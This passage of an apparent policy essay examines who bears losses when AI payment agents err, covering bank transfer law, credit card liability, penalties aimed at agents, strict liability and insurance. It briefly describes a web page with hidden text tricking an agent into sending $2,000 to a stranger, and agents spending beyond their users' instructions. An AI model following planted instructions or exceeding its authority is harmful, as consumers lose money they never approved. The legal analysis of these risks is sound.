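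Some lawyers for banks are less confident. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warned that banks might "unwittingly" underwrite agents' mistakes, since the regulation also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, concluded from a symposium it held on agent payments that existing consumer protection rules have "an uncertain application" to such payments. A representative of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, told members of Congress that they should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment it wasn't authorised to make. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for payment disputes, found no rule or guidance from the Bureau on AI agents as of November.

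It is clearer that a bank can't use its own terms to settle the matter against the consumer, because the Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. A bank also can't make consumers pay more because they were careless. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, even writing a PIN on the card doesn't increase a consumer's liability.

This matters most for leaked passwords. In one of the Bureau's examples, a consumer shares account details with a third party, such as a merchant or a lender, and a fraudster hacks into the third party's computers and uses the details to take money from the account. The Bureau considers that transfer unauthorised. An agent's developer is in much the same position as the merchant, since the consumer gave the password to the developer and not to the hacker. Citi's Section H, which treats the use of leaked details as authorised,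 therefore probably can't be enforced against a consumer whose password was stolen from the developer.

The same goes for Citi's refusal to accept an obligation to investigate. When a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer from a personal account, the bank has to investigate promptly and properly, whatever its terms say. The Bureau once found that an institution had broken the rules by summarily rejecting disputes because the consumer had bought from the same merchant before. An agent's earlier purchases from a shop shouldn't be enough to reject a dispute either.

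Fraud against the agent is harder to classify. A web page might contain hidden text that gets an agent to send $2,000 to a stranger. If a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing a password and then uses it, the transfer is unauthorised. But if the fraudster tricks the consumer into sending the money, the regulation generally gives no protection, because the consumer started the transfer. An agent that follows hidden instructions never reveals the password, so a bank would have a good argument that the consumer's own tool sent the money.

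Credit cards come under a different law, which usually caps the holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. That law treats a use as authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Chargeflow notes that nobody has tested this rule on AI agents. An agent with the holder's card and a history of approved purchases may well appear to have authority for the next one.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported on a banking conference in November where a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The proposal is attractive because providers are usually solvent and can change the software, but somebody would have to establish what the instructions were. According to the article, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper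 authorised.

### The Wal-Mart comparison

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that owners may be dead, abroad, hard to find or unable to pay, but they think that holding only humans liable would fail even without these problems.

Arbel and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a murderous rampage and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Holding Wal-Mart liable makes sense if a manager ordered the killing, if company policy encouraged it, or if better hiring or supervision would have prevented it. But Wal-Mart often can't know what an employee is planning, and it can't watch every employee all the time. The employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. The law therefore needs a way to influence the employee directly.

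Arbel and colleagues see the owners of AI agents in Wal-Mart's position. An agent's goals come from its training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working, and no human knows exactly what those goals are. An owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that the law should also threaten the agent with losing something it needs for its goals, such as money or computing power. They think this could work whether or not AI systems are conscious, because a system that pursues goals will respond to such losses.

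They want thick identification so that a penalty falls on the right system. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. Copies of an AI model could be like either pair of twins, so legal authorities would have to know which copies share goals before they could tell which ones a fine would deter.

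The comparison with an employee explains well why careful owners won't prevent every harm, but it is a less convincing guide to how a fine would affect an agent. An employee has a body, savings and a fear of prison before the law makes any threat. A shopping agent has nothing comparable unless the law first gives it control of assets, as in the proposed A-corp. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal consequences change. This is some evidence that models respond to penalties described to them, but it doesn't show that an agent halfway through a long task would abandon a profitable plan because a company might later lose a lawsuit.

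Owners also have powers over their agents that Wal-Mart doesn't have over its staff. They can record everything an agent does, block whole categories of purchase and have a second program approve each payment, as Meta's Sentinel does for messages that Muse sends to the internet. Supervision by software will miss things too, but it costs far less than having a person watch. Arbel and colleagues state that influencing the agent directly will be crucial "just as often" as influencing the owner will be useful, but they have no data on how often that is.

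### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability would put more pressure on owners without penalising software. The flower company would owe the rival $60,000 whether or not anyone could have foreseen the attack. American courts already apply this kind of rule to people who keep wild animals or use explosives. The owner would need only a rough idea of how much harm such agents cause on average, not a prediction of what this one will do. An owner who couldn't reduce that harm cheaply would have a reason to use the agent less, or to give it less money.

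Strict liability would also mean the rival doesn't have to prove what a reasonable owner would have done, which is difficult while hardly anyone has experience supervising agents. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes a related case for holding AI developers strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Dividing the loss between developer and owner might be better than placing all of it on either, because the developer can make every copy of the agent safer, while the owner decides what to ask it to do and how much it can spend.

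Any such rule assumes that the defendant can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed people who are "judgment-proof", meaning that they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. He concluded that they take too little care. They also have too little reason to buy liability insurance, he found, because it partly covers harm they would never have had to pay for themselves.

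For instance, suppose the flower company in the filter example has only $10,000 and its owner's personal property can't be taken to pay damages. Under strict liability, the company can lose at most $10,000, so cutting the risk from 2% to 0.5% saves it an expected $150 a year (1.5% of $10,000). The filter costs $500, so the company won't buy it, even though it would prevent $900 of expected damage. The company would need about $33,000 in assets for the filter to be worth buying.

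A negligence rule works slightly better in this example. A company with the filter would owe nothing, so buying it removes the whole 2% risk of paying, which makes it worthwhile for any company with more than $25,000. But the small company still wouldn't buy it, and anyone harmed by a company that did would get nothing.

Compulsory insurance can solve this if the insurer can check that the filter is installed and switched on. If the insurer covers the full $60,000 and charges only the expected cost, the premium is $1,200 without the filter and $300 with it, so even the small company would spend $500 on the filter to save $900. If the insurer can't check, it has to charge every customer the same premium, and nobody has a financial reason to install the filter. In his 2005 work on compulsory insurance, Shavell made the general point that when insurers can't observe how careful their customers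 are, insurance compensates victims but can make customers less careful.

An insurer may find agents easier to check than people, because it could ask for logs, spending limits and proof of which software is running. But it would have trouble setting a price, because there are few records of past losses. Insurers also prefer risks that don't all go wrong together, and one faulty update could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

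Compulsory insurance also reaches only people who comply. Roughly one in seven American drivers has no insurance even though nearly every state requires it, and a thief who runs an agent under a stolen name is unlikely to buy a policy. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the rival florist for its flowers, but it would not deter the thief.

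For ordinary owners, strict liability with insurance seems a better first step than penalties aimed at software, because it relies on institutions that already exist. Arbel and colleagues' argument becomes stronger if agents keep causing serious harm even when their owners are insured and have installed every available filter.

### What a wrong name is still worth

An investigator who reaches the wrong person usually still gets a lead. The lender can name the brother, and the worker has the messages offering the job. A victim of identity theft may remember where they last used the stolen document, and the account opened in their name will have a login history, a phone number and other payments. As in Chapman's case, the records connected to a false name can be more useful than the name.

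These leads are most useful when someone follows them quickly, because companies delete logs and money can pass through several accounts within an hour. An investigator who spends the first month on the wrong suspect may find few leads left.

Someone wrongly suspected may lose much more than a month. In Operation Ore, which began in 2002, British police investigated more than 7,000 people whose card details appeared in the records of an American company that sold access to child abuse images. Many were guilty, but some were victims of card fraud. BBC News reported in 2008 on Simon Bunce, a businessman whom police had arrested in 2004. His employer dismissed him and members of his family cut him off. He later established that someone had used his card details from a computer in Indonesia. The police found no evidence against him and took no further action.

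In that case the card record correctly identified the card's owner but was wrong about who had used it. Agents could make such mistakes more common, because purchases by the owner's agent and by a thief's agent can look identical on a statement. Checking the computer's location could have cleared Bunce before his arrest. For an agent's purchase, the equivalent check would be to find out whose account with the agent's developer the instruction came from, before treating the cardholder as a suspect. A bank that only wants its $400 has less reason to check, and it may send the victim's debt to a collection agency first.
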